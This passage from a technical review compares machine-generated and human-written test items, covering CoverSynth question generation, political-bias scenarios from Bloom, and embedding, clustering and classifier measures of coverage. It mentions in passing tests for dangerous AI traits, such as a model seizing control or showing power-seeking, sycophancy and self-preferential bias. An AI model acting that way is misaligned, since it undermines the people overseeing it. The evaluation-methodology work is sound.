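Hussain and Nielbo's keyword set also shows that making generated queries shorter does not make them realistic. Its queries were nearly as long as the real ones, averaging 6.5 words against 7.0. But the most resource-intensive form of the extra step raised the share of queries with results by 32.9 percentage points on the keyword set and by only 14.2 points on the real queries. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this difference to vocabulary. Real users tend to type the name of a topic, which often matches an article directly, whereas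 the generated phrases used a wider range of words, not all of which appeared in the articles.

### Generating questions from a coverage plan

If generators leave gaps by default, one remedy is to tell them what to cover. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from the company Scale AI that does this for document search.

The program splits a collection into passages and has a language model label the concepts in each one. It links related concepts and groups them into clusters to map the subject matter. A model also proposes several kinds of user who might search the collection. The program then requests questions, each based on a passage or group of passages, a kind of user and one of eight question types, such as procedural or comparative. It prioritizes documents with few questions so far. Software checks that every supporting quotation appears word for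 word in its source.

The program deliberately includes unanswerable questions. It creates each one from a question with a known answer by asking for something the documents lack, adding a false premise, removing a necessary detail or making a reference ambiguous. It keeps the new question only if one model confirms the fault and another fails to find an answer.

Sharma and colleagues measured coverage in two main ways. One is the share of topic clusters that no question touches. The other is how evenly the questions spread over a grid of *K* kinds of question. If *p* is the share of questions in a given cell, the evenness is

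−Σ *p* log *p* / log *K*

where the sum runs over all the cells. It equals 1 if every cell holds the same number of questions and 0 if one cell holds them all. For the 18 cells of the power-seeking table, the formula gives 0.64 for the generated set and 0.80 for the human-written one.

In the comparison with CoverSynth, the human-written question sets had the larger gaps. For a collection of IBM technical support notes, the human-written questions missed 31% of the topic clusters, while CoverSynth's missed 18%. For RepLiQA, a collection of invented company policies, the human-written questions missed 57% and CoverSynth's missed 2%. The human-written questions were also spread less evenly over a grid of 32 kinds of question, with evenness scores of 0.41 against CoverSynth's 0.91 for the support notes and 0.35 against 0.77 for the policies.

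The comparison method favored CoverSynth in two ways. The grid has the same question types that CoverSynth uses to plan its questions, so a high score partly reflects the program following its own plan. The researchers also built each of these collections from documents that the human-written questions cite, then added others until the additions made up 40% of the total. The human-written questions did not draw on the added documents, so some of the untouched clusters result from how the researchers assembled the collections.

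CoverSynth's questions were also harder in one respect, the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found. All nine search systems in the test cited every document needed for the answer on 91% of the human-written RepLiQA questions, but on only 12% of the generated ones. Much of this gap may be because 72 of the 100 generated questions needed more than one document, while the human-written questions needed only one. On the support notes, however, the best system located the exact supporting text slightly better for generated questions than for human-written ones.

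Gill and colleagues used a 2024 model and filtered its questions for validity. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and had their program revise questions that copied the wording of a passage or gave away the answer. Generated questions evidently do not have to be easy, but nobody has separated the effect of the newer model from the effect of the instructions.

CoverSynth's planned unanswerable questions revealed a weakness that the human-written sets could not. The unanswerable human-written questions in the comparison all asked for information missing from the documents, while CoverSynth also included questions with false premises and questions that lacked a necessary detail. Six agents, all based on Claude models, recognized false premises at least 85% of the time on average, but none recognized more than 42% of the questions that lacked a necessary detail. Those rates are based on few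 questions, with only five and 12 of the latter kind in the two collections.

### Even coverage or realistic coverage

Sharma and colleagues treat an even spread of questions as a strength, while Kucia and Gawlik warn that it misleads. They have different uses in mind. Estimating how often a chatbot will fail its users requires questions in roughly the proportions that users ask them. If a quarter of students' questions are about the academic calendar, about a quarter of the test questions should be too. Finding any kind of question on which the chatbot fails requires some questions of every kind, including rare ones.

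Tests for dangerous traits are usually meant to find any situation in which the behavior occurs, because a model that seizes control in one situation in 10,000 is still a problem. An evenly spread set of questions makes sense for that purpose, but its average score does not estimate how often the behavior will occur in use. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how closely their questions resemble real traffic.

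### Political scenarios from different writers

The nearest equivalent for behavioral tests comes from Gupta and colleagues, who varied the model that invents scenarios for Bloom. They asked for 100 single-turn scenarios to test political bias and repeated each version of the experiment three times. Another model sorted the results by topic, question type and political slant.

The four models' questions covered a similar range of topics but differed in type and political slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for the tested model's opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Kimi K2 wrote more questions with a conservative slant than the others, while Grok 4's questions leaned Democratic and GPT-5's were neutral. As with the reading questions, checking only the topics would have missed these differences.

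Loaded questions matter for coverage because a model may answer neutral questions fairly but lean to one side when a question is loaded. A set written by GPT-5 would contain few loaded questions, so evaluators would have few chances to see this.

Small changes to the instructions also shifted the mix. Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the whole set more charged. Giving the model web access and suggesting that it look at the two main American parties' sites made the set neutral and mostly about policy. The evidence on reasoning effort is inconsistent. The main text reports no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but the appendix reports that turning extended reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

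None of these versions produced many cultural questions. The researchers noticed this because their scheme, which drew on OpenAI's published work on political bias, had a category for such questions. They did not compare the scenarios with a human-written set, so it is unclear whether people would have written more.

Gupta and colleagues' study of self-preferential bias is closer to a comparison with human design. Anthropic's earlier test showed a model several items, labeled one as its own work and asked it to choose the best. Without examples of this format, Claude Opus 4.1 left it out and wrote looser scenarios that the original test lacked. In one, a model ranked three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method similar to Claude's. The researchers consider both formats valid, but the earlier one brought out the bias more reliably in all four models they tested.

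### A mixed set with no comparison by source

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, had material for a much larger comparison. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy and power-seeking. The scenarios came from Bloom, from Petri (an automated tool that probes models for worrying behavior), and from people who drew on documented incidents and their own experience of attacking models. Each scenario is tagged with its source.

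The paper does not report how many scenarios came from each source, and it gives no scores or realism ratings by source. People reviewed every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behavior, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that systematic gaps may remain.

If the released data include the source tags, other researchers could make the comparison without writing anything new. They could count the scenarios from each source for each behavior and check whether models fail the hand-written ones more often. They could also check the source of the 27 scenarios on which all 24 models received the same score. If most came from Bloom, that would suggest generated behavioral tests share the weakness Gill and colleagues found in reading questions.

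### Omissions that recur

The best-supported omission is of requests that cannot be met. Both retrieval studies found fewer of them in generated sets than among requests from real users. Sharma and colleagues also report that two sets from an earlier generator, MiRAGE, contained only answerable questions. This is probably because these generators start from a document and write questions that it answers.

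Behavioral generators may have a similar tendency. Bloom takes a description of a behavior and designs each scenario to elicit it, so it may leave out situations in which nothing invites the behavior, as in the empty bottom row of the power-seeking table. None of these studies tested this.

Skewed proportions also recur in the students' questions and the political scenarios. Entirely missing subjects are rarer, with the academic calendar the only clear case and the cultural questions a possible one. Even Dev's study left it unclear whether any topic was absent or just less common.

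Other omissions have appeared in only one kind of test so far. Lower difficulty appeared in reading comprehension, though CoverSynth's results partly contradict that finding. A need for live or personal information appeared only in the students' questions, and a political slant that depends on the writer appeared only in Bloom's scenarios.

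## Comparing the two sets in embedding space

Researchers found most of the omissions described so far by sorting questions into categories. That works only if one of the categories covers whatever the generated set leaves out. Embeddings avoid this problem because researchers can look directly for human-written items with no generated item nearby.

The result depends on how close two items must be to count as near, which the available measures define differently. It also depends on what text the program embeds, such as the whole item or only a description of the situation in it.

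### Measures of spread

Some measures use only one set. Dev used two of them to compare how widely the old and new generated questions spread through embedding space. The Normalized Volume Ratio measures how large a region a set occupies, and Embedding Diversity Entropy measures how evenly the items fill it.

Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026), in *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, used similar measures on questions that a structured knowledge base should be able to answer. One is the average distance of a set's *n* embeddings *e*ᵢ from their mean *ē*:

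(1/*n*) Σ ‖*e*ᵢ − *ē*‖

For the other, they sorted a set's questions into five clusters and used the same kind of entropy formula as the CoverSynth study to measure how evenly the questions spread over them.

Measures of this kind cannot find a gap. Suppose someone adds the same vector *s* to every embedding in the generated set. The mean moves by *s* too, so every item stays at the same distance from it. The clusters keep their members and the set still fills a region of the same size and shape. Volume and entropy are therefore unchanged, even if the whole set has moved far away from the human-written items. With one number per item, for example, generated items at 0.5, 1.5 and 1.8 have exactly the same spread as items at 100.5, 101.5 and 101.8. Only the first three lie among human-written items at 0, 1 and 2. (Many embedding programs scale every embedding to length 1, which rules out a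 simple shift, but rotating the whole set has the same effect.)

Finding gaps between two sets requires comparing individual items, because sets with similar average embeddings can still contain different items. Alharbi and colleagues had several models write questions for a knowledge base about music. The average embeddings of the GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 questions had a similarity of 0.84, where 1 is the maximum, but no question in either set had a close match in the other.

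### Matching items by similarity

The most direct way to do this is to set a cutoff for similarity. Researchers usually use cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A human-written item counts as covered if its similarity to at least one generated item is *c* or more. Coverage is the fraction of human-written items that are covered.

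Choosing *c* is the difficult part. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, used human judgments to choose it. A user story describes in one sentence what someone wants from a piece of software. For example, a parent might want to enroll children in a summer camp. Three annotators read 120 pairs of stories without seeing the similarity scores. A pair counted as a match if at least two annotators thought the stories meant the same thing. The table groups the pairs by similarity.

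| Cosine similarity | Pairs judged to match |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0 of 20 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 2 of 20 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 10 of 20 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 19 of 20 |

The researchers used two cutoffs. Of the pairs above 0.8, 72.5% matched, and of those above 0.85, 95% did. Half of the pairs between 0.8 and 0.85 matched, so the lower cutoff includes ten false matches from that range, while the higher one excludes ten true matches.

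They then applied both cutoffs to an interviewing exercise. In an earlier experiment, 30 students had each interviewed a person who played a customer wanting software for a summer camp. The customer answered from 53 reference stories that the students never saw, and each student then wrote 50 to 60 stories. Quattrocchi and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten language models, using 30 copies of each model as the students and one more copy as the customer.

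At a cutoff of 0.8, the pooled stories from Claude 3 Sonnet covered 96% of the reference stories, those from GPT-4 covered 75% and those from the students covered 53%. Raising the cutoff slightly, to 0.85, lowered coverage only to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but to 43% for GPT-4 and 15% for the students.

The models also had an advantage because the copy playing the customer could see the reference stories when it answered, so it could pass on their wording almost unchanged. The students listened to a person and wrote down what they understood, so they may have recorded the same needs in words that the embedding program placed further from the reference stories.

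A comparison among the students supports this suspicion. They all had the same brief and the same customer, yet at a cutoff of 0.8, one student's stories covered on average only 1.4% of another's, which is less than one story. If one student's stories had been the reference set and another's the generated set, almost all of the reference set would have appeared to be missing. The coverage figure doesn't show whether the students wrote about different features or the cutoff missed needs they shared but phrased differently.

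A *human-against-human control* is a measurement between two human-written samples. It shows what score to expect when people wrote both sets, so that a generated set isn't held to a standard that human-written sets don't meet.

### Recall and coverage from nearest neighbors

A fixed cutoff also treats crowded and sparse parts of embedding space alike. If people wrote forty items about server passwords and three about company mergers, two password items might describe the same situation only if they are very close, while two merger items might do so even when they are further apart.

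Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, let the spacing of the items set the distance. They developed the method for images, but it works for any embeddings. Each generated item *g* gets a sphere with radius *r*(*g*), the distance to its *k*th nearest neighbor among the other generated items. Recall is the share of human-written items that fall inside at least one of these spheres:

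recall = share of human-written items *h* with ‖*h* − *g*‖ ≤ *r*(*g*) for at least one generated item *g*

Precision swaps the roles. It is the share of generated items that fall inside at least one sphere around a human-written item.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed an alternative to recall that they call coverage. It puts the spheres around the human-written items, so *r*(*h*) is the distance from *h* to its *k*th nearest human-written neighbor:

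coverage = share of human-written items *h* with ‖*h* − *g*‖ ≤ *r*(*h*) for at least one generated item *g*

The formulas differ only in which set's radii they use, but this can change the result substantially. Suppose each embedding is a single number and *k* is 1. The human-written items are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generated items are at 0.5, 1.5, 1.8 and 30. The table shows the recall calculation.

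| Generated item | Distance to nearest generated neighbor | Range it reaches | Human-written items in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | none |
| 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 | 2 |
| 30 | 28.2 | 1.8 to 58.2 | 2, 10, 11, 12 |

Every human-written item falls in some range, so recall is 1.0. But the items at 10, 11 and 12 are in range only because the item at 30 is so far from everything else that it gets a very large radius. That item could be a garbled question, and without it recall would be 0.5.

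Coverage avoids this problem because it draws its spheres around the human-written items. Each of these items is 1 away from its nearest human-written neighbor, so each sphere has a radius of 1. The spheres around the items at 0, 1 and 2 each contain a generated item, and those around the items at 10, 11 and 12 do not, so coverage is 0.5 with or without the stray item. Naeem and colleagues prefer spheres around the human-written items because models tend to produce more outliers than people do.

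Recall can also be too low when the generated items are close together. Suppose the human-written items are at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and the generated items are at 14, 14.5, 15 and 15.5. Each generated item has a radius of only 0.5, so no human-written item falls within range and recall is 0. Each human-written item has a radius of 10, so the ones at 10 and 20 have generated items within range, and coverage is 0.5.

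In the extreme case of exact duplicates, a question that appears more than *k* times has a radius of zero and adds almost nothing to recall. Some of Anthropic's original generated questions appeared more than ten times, so anyone measuring recall on them should remove the duplicates first.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) describes an earlier proposal to report the lower of the two figures, which gives 0.5 in the first example and 0 in the second. This guards against the stray item, but the crowded set still scores as if it had missed everything.

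### The score of a perfect set

Even a generated set with no gap would usually score below 1. Naeem and colleagues worked out what coverage to expect when *n* human-written and *m* generated items come from exactly the same source:

1 − [(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *k*)] / [(*m* + *n* − 1)(*m* + *n* − 2)…(*m* + *n* − *k*)]

An item is uncovered when its *k* nearest neighbors in the combined set are all human-written, and the fraction is the probability of this. For large sets of equal size, the whole expression approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 when *k* is 1 and 0.969 when *k* is 5.

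For the first example above, with six human-written items, four generated ones and *k* = 1, the formula gives an expected coverage of 0.44 when there is no gap, so a coverage of 0.5 is not by itself evidence of one. The three uncovered items are all neighbors, which is more suggestive of a gap. Naeem and colleagues recommend a *k* of 5, so that a set with no gap scores close to 1.

The formula also shows that coverage falls slowly as a generated set gets worse. Suppose the sets are large and equal in size, *k* is 5, and half the generated items are useless while the rest match the human source perfectly. Expected coverage is still 0.87, which on its own might suggest that the set is nearly complete.

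A single generated item can cover many human-written ones, so Salvy and colleagues propose a stricter version of coverage, Clipped Coverage. A human-written item gets full credit only if its sphere contains at least *k* generated items. With *k* = 5, a human-written item with one generated item in its sphere gets a credit of 0.2. They rescale the total so that a score of 0.5 means the generated set is as good as one in which half the items are useless. Clipped Coverage also partly accounts for frequency, since a region full of human-written items needs more than a few generated ones.

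Recall has no such formula because the expected score for a perfect set depends on how the items are arranged. Researchers have to measure that score on two human-written samples.

### Synthetic case notes

Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, did this for notes that social workers write after contact with a client. An American agency that helps people with housing gave them access to 62,901 usable notes about 1,681 clients. The real notes are private, so the researchers built a synthetic set to publish instead. They used a model on their own computers to extract facts from the real notes, such as a client's problems and the services offered. They then sampled invented case histories from the statistics of these facts, and GPT-5.2 turned the histories into 3,137 notes about 87 fictional clients.

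They compared the synthetic notes with real ones using two embedding models and a *k* of 5. For the control, they drew two separate samples of 2,000 real notes, compared them in the same way and repeated this ten times.

| Measure | BGE-Large: synthetic and real | BGE-Large: real and real | MPNet: synthetic and real | MPNet: real and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.690 | 0.806 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
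| Recall | 0.144 | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.843 |
| Coverage | 0.566 | 0.971 | 0.604 | 0.972 |

In the control, real notes reach a precision of only 0.806 against each other, so the synthetic notes' 0.690 is better than it first appears. Most synthetic notes are about as close to real ones as another real note would be. Their recall of 0.144 is still very low, at 18% of what real notes achieve. The control figures for coverage almost exactly match the 0.969 that the formula predicts.

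With BGE-Large, coverage suggests that the synthetic set is about half complete, while recall suggests that it misses most of the real notes. One likely reason is crowding, as in the second example with single numbers. If the synthetic notes lie among the real ones but closer together, their spheres are small and contain few real notes. The spheres around the more scattered real notes are larger and more likely to contain synthetic notes. High precision with low recall fits this explanation, but Lin and colleagues do not report the radii that would confirm it.

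The scale of coverage explains much of the remaining disagreement between coverage and recall. With samples of equal size and a *k* of 5, coverage would be about 0.566 if only 18% of the synthetic notes came from the same source as the real ones and the others added no coverage. For MPNet's 0.604, the share is about 20%. These shares are close to the recall ratios of 18% and 26%. The match is partly luck, since recall, like coverage, doesn't fall in a straight line, but the two measures disagree much less than they appear to from the raw numbers.

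At least some of the difference is in content. About 42% of the real notes recorded contact with someone other than the client, compared with 7% of the synthetic ones. About 9% of the real notes were email threads, which the researchers did not try to generate. But the embeddings also reflect abbreviations, missing punctuation and other habits of busy caseworkers, so the recall figure can't show how much of the shortfall comes from situations the synthetic notes don't cover.

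The control is also weak because both of its samples come from the same agency and the same caseworkers, and probably share many clients. Notes from a second agency would score lower against them. Likewise, two halves of a crowdworker-written set of test items share writers and instructions, while two teams working independently might differ almost as much as the students did. Comparing the halves shows how much a score falls short through sampling alone. To judge whether a model leaves out more than another team of people would, an evaluator needs to compare independent teams, because that comparison shows how much people differ when they start from the same task.

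### Matching the size of the samples

A control must also be the same size as the generated set. Even a perfect set of 3,137 notes would have an expected coverage of only 0.22 when measured against all 62,901 real notes.

Lin and colleagues faced this problem when they compared whole clients. They used 33 numbers to describe each client who had more than one note, such as how many different problems the notes mentioned and how often the client's housing situation changed. They counted a real client as covered if a synthetic one lay within a fixed distance, which they set to the median distance between a real client and the nearest other real client.

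The 54 synthetic clients covered 4.3% of the 1,331 real ones, while 54 randomly chosen real clients covered 18.6% of the remaining real ones. Most of the synthetic set's shortfall from full coverage is therefore due to its small size, but sample size does not explain the 14.3-point difference between the two sets. For clients with a single note, the synthetic set did much better, covering 26.3% compared with 31.7% for a real sample of the same size.

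The distance mattered as much here as the cutoff did for user stories. Widening it from the median to the 95th percentile of the real distances raised the synthetic coverage of clients with several notes from 4.3% to 81.6%. Either figure would be misleading without a control at the same distance.

### Comparing cluster shares

Recall and coverage mostly measure whether a neighborhood contains any generated item. To detect situations that the generated set includes too rarely, researchers can pool both sets, cluster the embeddings, and compare what share of each set falls in each cluster. This is an automatic version of the power-seeking table, with clusters in place of cells.

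A standard way to compare the shares is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If a cluster holds a share *p* of the human-written items and *q* of the generated ones, the divergence from human to generated is

*D*(human‖generated) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

and the divergence in the other direction is

*D*(generated‖human) = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

Both are 0 if the shares are identical. Suppose three clusters have human-written shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and generated shares of 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, they contribute as follows.

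| Cluster | Human-written share | Generated share | Human to generated | Generated to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.17 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

Cluster C holds a fifth of the human-written items but only 1% of the generated ones. It dominates the divergence from human to generated because that sum weights each cluster by its share of the human-written items. It adds little to the divergence from generated to human, which weights clusters by their share of the generated items. A larger divergence from human to generated therefore suggests that the generated set leaves out something people wrote about. If the generated set instead contained a cluster that people rarely wrote about, the divergence from generated to human would be larger.

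If the generated set has no items at all in a cluster that people used, *q* is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Researchers avoid this by adding a small amount to every share, which is called smoothing. Another option is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far each set is from the average of the two, *M*:

*JS* = ½ *D*(human‖*M*) + ½ *D*(generated‖*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite and runs from 0 to 0.69. In the example it is 0.06. Because it treats both sets alike, it can't distinguish missing items from extra ones.

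Clustering can also introduce errors. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that Sajjadi and colleagues' cluster-based method gave misleading scores when an image generator produced many near-identical pictures. They suspect that these pictures formed clusters with no real images in them, which made good output look unrealistic. Using fewer clusters reduced that error but exaggerated recall.

The number of clusters also has to suit the number of items. If two samples of *n* items each come from the same source and are sorted into *K* clusters, their Jensen–Shannon divergence will be roughly (*K* − 1)/(4*n*) by chance. With 180 items in each set, about the number of new questions Dev published per category, this chance level is about 0.03 for 20 clusters and above 0.1 for 100. A chance level above 0.1 could hide a real gap or be mistaken for one.

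### Simulated and real users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of this kind. It compares simulated users of chatbots with real ones. Developers use language models to play the user when they test an assistant, much as Bloom does. The study tested 24 of these simulators, of which 22 were general-purpose models told to act like a user and two were models trained specifically to imitate users.

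Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 WildChat conversations in which real users wanted code and 5,000 in which they wanted a piece of writing. They gave each simulator a summary of what the real user had wanted and let it talk to an assistant, producing one simulated conversation for every real one.

They did not embed the conversations directly. A language model first described how each user behaved, with instructions to leave out the subject of the conversation. The description covered six facets:

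- how fully and directly the user makes requests
- how the user responds to the assistant's answers
- what background the user provides, and when
- communication style, such as tone, length and politeness
- what each message does in the conversation, such as making a claim or accepting a proposal
- labels for each message from a fixed list, such as "inform", "request" or "thank"

The researchers embedded these descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters and compared the shares. As a human-against-human control, they paired each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal.

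The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. With 5,000 conversations on each side and 500 clusters, chance alone would give about 0.025, so the method found essentially no difference between them. Every simulator was much further from the real users. The closest was Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding, at 0.246, and UserLM-8b for writing, at 0.411. UserLM-8b, one of the two trained simulators, was trained on data from WildChat, so its training data may include some of these conversations. The furthest was Qwen3.5-2B, at 0.608 for coding and 0.660 for writing, close to the maximum of 0.69.

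The size of the gap depended heavily on the facet. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users for coding.

| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.229 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.408 |
| Background | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.242 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.356 |
| What each message does | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.431 |
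| Fixed labels | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.505 |
| All six together | 0.028 | 0.246 | 0.349 |

Two groups of real users differ by 0.321 on fixed labels, more than ten times the figure for most other facets. Without this control, fixed labels would look like Gemini 3.1 Pro's worst facet by a wide margin. Mehri and colleagues don't explain why real users differ so much here, but 500 clusters may be far too many for descriptions that are only short lists of labels. The gap in communication style is more convincing, because real users barely differ on that facet.

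A test of coverage should discount style, even though style matters for a realistic simulator. Requests and background are the facets closest to a situation, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro was much nearer to real users.

### Raw text and descriptions

Mehri and colleagues repeated the analysis on the text itself to see whether the descriptions were necessary. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the divergence was 0.054 for whole conversations, 0.070 for the user's messages alone and 0.248 for the descriptions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 0.042, 0.071 and 0.427. Someone who embedded only the raw coding conversations would have concluded that the simulators closely matched real users.

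This result arises because each simulator got its goal from a real conversation, so both sets covered the same subjects, and embeddings of raw text largely reflect subject matter. For writing, the raw text did show a sizable gap (0.282 for GPT-5.4), but the descriptions showed a larger one (0.479). The researchers did not report a human-against-human control for the raw text, which would have shown how much of the smaller figures was due to chance.

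Test items for a trait can mislead in the same way. The hundred chats that each offer the model influence over a different institution would be widely spread in embedding space because their subjects differ. Human-written items about the same institutions may then appear to have close matches among the chats, even if they put an agent in a position to take control without being asked. An evaluator could instead have a model describe who offers the power, what is at stake and what the tested model can do, and then embed those descriptions. But the comparison will miss any feature the descriptions leave out, such as whether the tested model has anything to hide.

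### Checks on the method

Mehri and colleagues tested whether their clusters made sense to people. They showed 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and asked which was the odd one out. Across 25 sets, the students chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters group similar descriptions, but the students never saw the conversations, so it does not show that the descriptions were accurate.

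The researchers also tested whether their technical choices affected how the simulators ranked by distance from real users. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.97 across three embedding models, and at least 0.98 when they used between 50 and 2,000 clusters instead of 500. A classifier trained on the same embeddings also easily separated real users from simulated ones.

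A ranking that stays the same across embedding models is reassuring for anyone choosing between simulators. But an evaluator with only one generated set needs to know whether the gap between that set and real users is large, and two embedding models can produce the same ranking but different gaps.

The Kullback–Leibler figures need more caution than the Jensen–Shannon ones. The paper treats the two directions as signs of missing and extra behavior, and for most simulators they are nearly equal, such as 0.261 and 0.265 for GPT-5.4 on coding. But without smoothing, the two directions must add up to at least four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and here the sum is only about twice as large. The figures are consistent with smoothing that averages each set's shares with a uniform distribution. In the three-cluster example, this would reduce 0.44 and 0.20 to 0.033 and 0.031, and the difference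 that indicates a gap would almost vanish. The near-equal figures are therefore weak evidence that simulators add as much unusual behavior as they leave out. Examining individual clusters is more informative. When the researchers did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found that it missed terse, businesslike users and added overly grateful ones.

Some of the measured gap may come from the setup. The real users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model, and people adjust to the assistant they are using. The summaries of goals may also have dropped background that the real users had. WildChat comes from a free public website that probably attracts many programmers, so matching it perfectly would still leave out other kinds of users.

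Mixing generators helped a little. Drawing half the conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and half from GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence for coding to 0.226, from 0.246 for the better of the two alone. Combining two simulators that behaved alike did not help, and many were similar. In 30% of simulator pairs, the divergence was below 0.10, less than half that between even the best simulator and real users. Several models may therefore leave many of the same gaps, which using more models to write a test will not necessarily fill.

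## Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Measures in embedding space depend on choices such as a similarity cutoff or a number of clusters, but a classifier needs neither. Researchers train it on labeled items from both sets, and it learns whatever differences help it predict whether a person or a model wrote an item.

A good score is harder to interpret. Dev's perceptron, for example, could have used topics, layout or phrasing to reach its 99%. A classifier can perfectly separate two sets that cover the same situations, and it can do barely better than guessing even when one set has a serious gap.

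### How the test works

Statisticians call this method a *classifier two-sample test*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps for two sets of equal size:

1. Label each item as human-written or generated.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that a person wrote an item.
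4. Use it to label the held-out items, counting an item as human-written if the probability is above 0.5, and record the share it gets right.
5. Compare that share with the score to expect if the sets did not differ.

Accuracy must be measured on held-out items because a flexible classifier can memorize its training items and score 100% on them even if both sets came from the same source.

If the sets do not differ, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on *n* held-out items will average 0.5, with a standard error of 1/(2√*n*). If an evaluator has 180 items of each kind and holds out half of them, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, and accuracy has to reach about 56% to be significant at the usual 5% level. The evaluator can also find the chance level by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the training, several hundred times.

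Raw accuracy is misleading when the two sets differ in size. In their study of synthetic case notes, Lin and colleagues had far more real clients than synthetic ones, so they used balanced accuracy. This measure averages the classifier's accuracy on each set, so a classifier that always picks the larger set scores 50%.

Because the data must be split, using more items for training makes a better classifier but leaves fewer items to test it on. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small data sets for this reason. Accuracy also discards information because it treats a probability of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019), in *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, build their test on the probabilities instead.

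Many researchers report the *AUC* (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen human-written item a higher probability of being human-written than a randomly chosen model-written one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### What accuracy measures

The best accuracy any classifier could reach depends on the *total variation distance* between the sets. For any region *A* of the situation space or of embedding space, let *P*(*A*) be the share of human-written items in it and *Q*(*A*) the share of generated ones. The distance is the largest difference that any region gives:

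*TV* = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

It is 0 if the sets match and 1 if they do not overlap at all. It also equals the smallest share of one set that someone would have to change to make it match the other. For balanced sets, the formula in *Mimic and Classify* (2018) for the lowest possible error implies that

best accuracy = ½ + ½ *TV*

The best classifier labels items "human" wherever human-written items are more common and "generated" everywhere else. If *A* is the region it labels "human", it correctly labels a share *P*(*A*) of the human-written items and 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the generated ones. Its average accuracy on the two sets is therefore ½ + ½(*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)).

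In the power-seeking table, the two sets overlap by 59%, so the distance is 0.41. Someone who knew only an item's cell could correctly guess which set it came from at most 70.5% of the time. The empty bottom row accounts for 0.30 of the distance. The other 0.11 comes from cells that contain items from both sets but more human-written ones.

A trained classifier may fall short of the best possible accuracy, so its score gives only a lower bound on the distance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) calculates this bound by adding the shares of the two sets that the classifier labels correctly, subtracting 1, and then subtracting a margin for chance. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 80% of 200 held-out human-written items and 70% of 200 generated ones, the distance is at least 0.50 minus a margin of 0.07, or 0.43. This bound is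 more useful than a finding that the sets differ, because two sets almost never come from exactly the same source, and a good classifier with enough data will always find some difference.

Total variation distance counts every kind of difference, so it does not measure gaps. Suppose a generated set covers the same situations as the human-written one in the same proportions, but every generated item ends with a blank line and no human-written item does. The distance is then 1 and a classifier can reach 100% accuracy, even though there is no gap.

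Suppose the two sets have the same style, and the generated set matches the human-written one except that it lacks a region containing 5% of the human-written items. The best classifier labels everything in that region "human" and everything else "generated". It correctly classifies all the generated items but only 5% of the human-written ones, for an accuracy of 52.5%. The table shows the best accuracy for gaps of several sizes and the number of held-out items needed for the excess over 50% to equal two standard errors.

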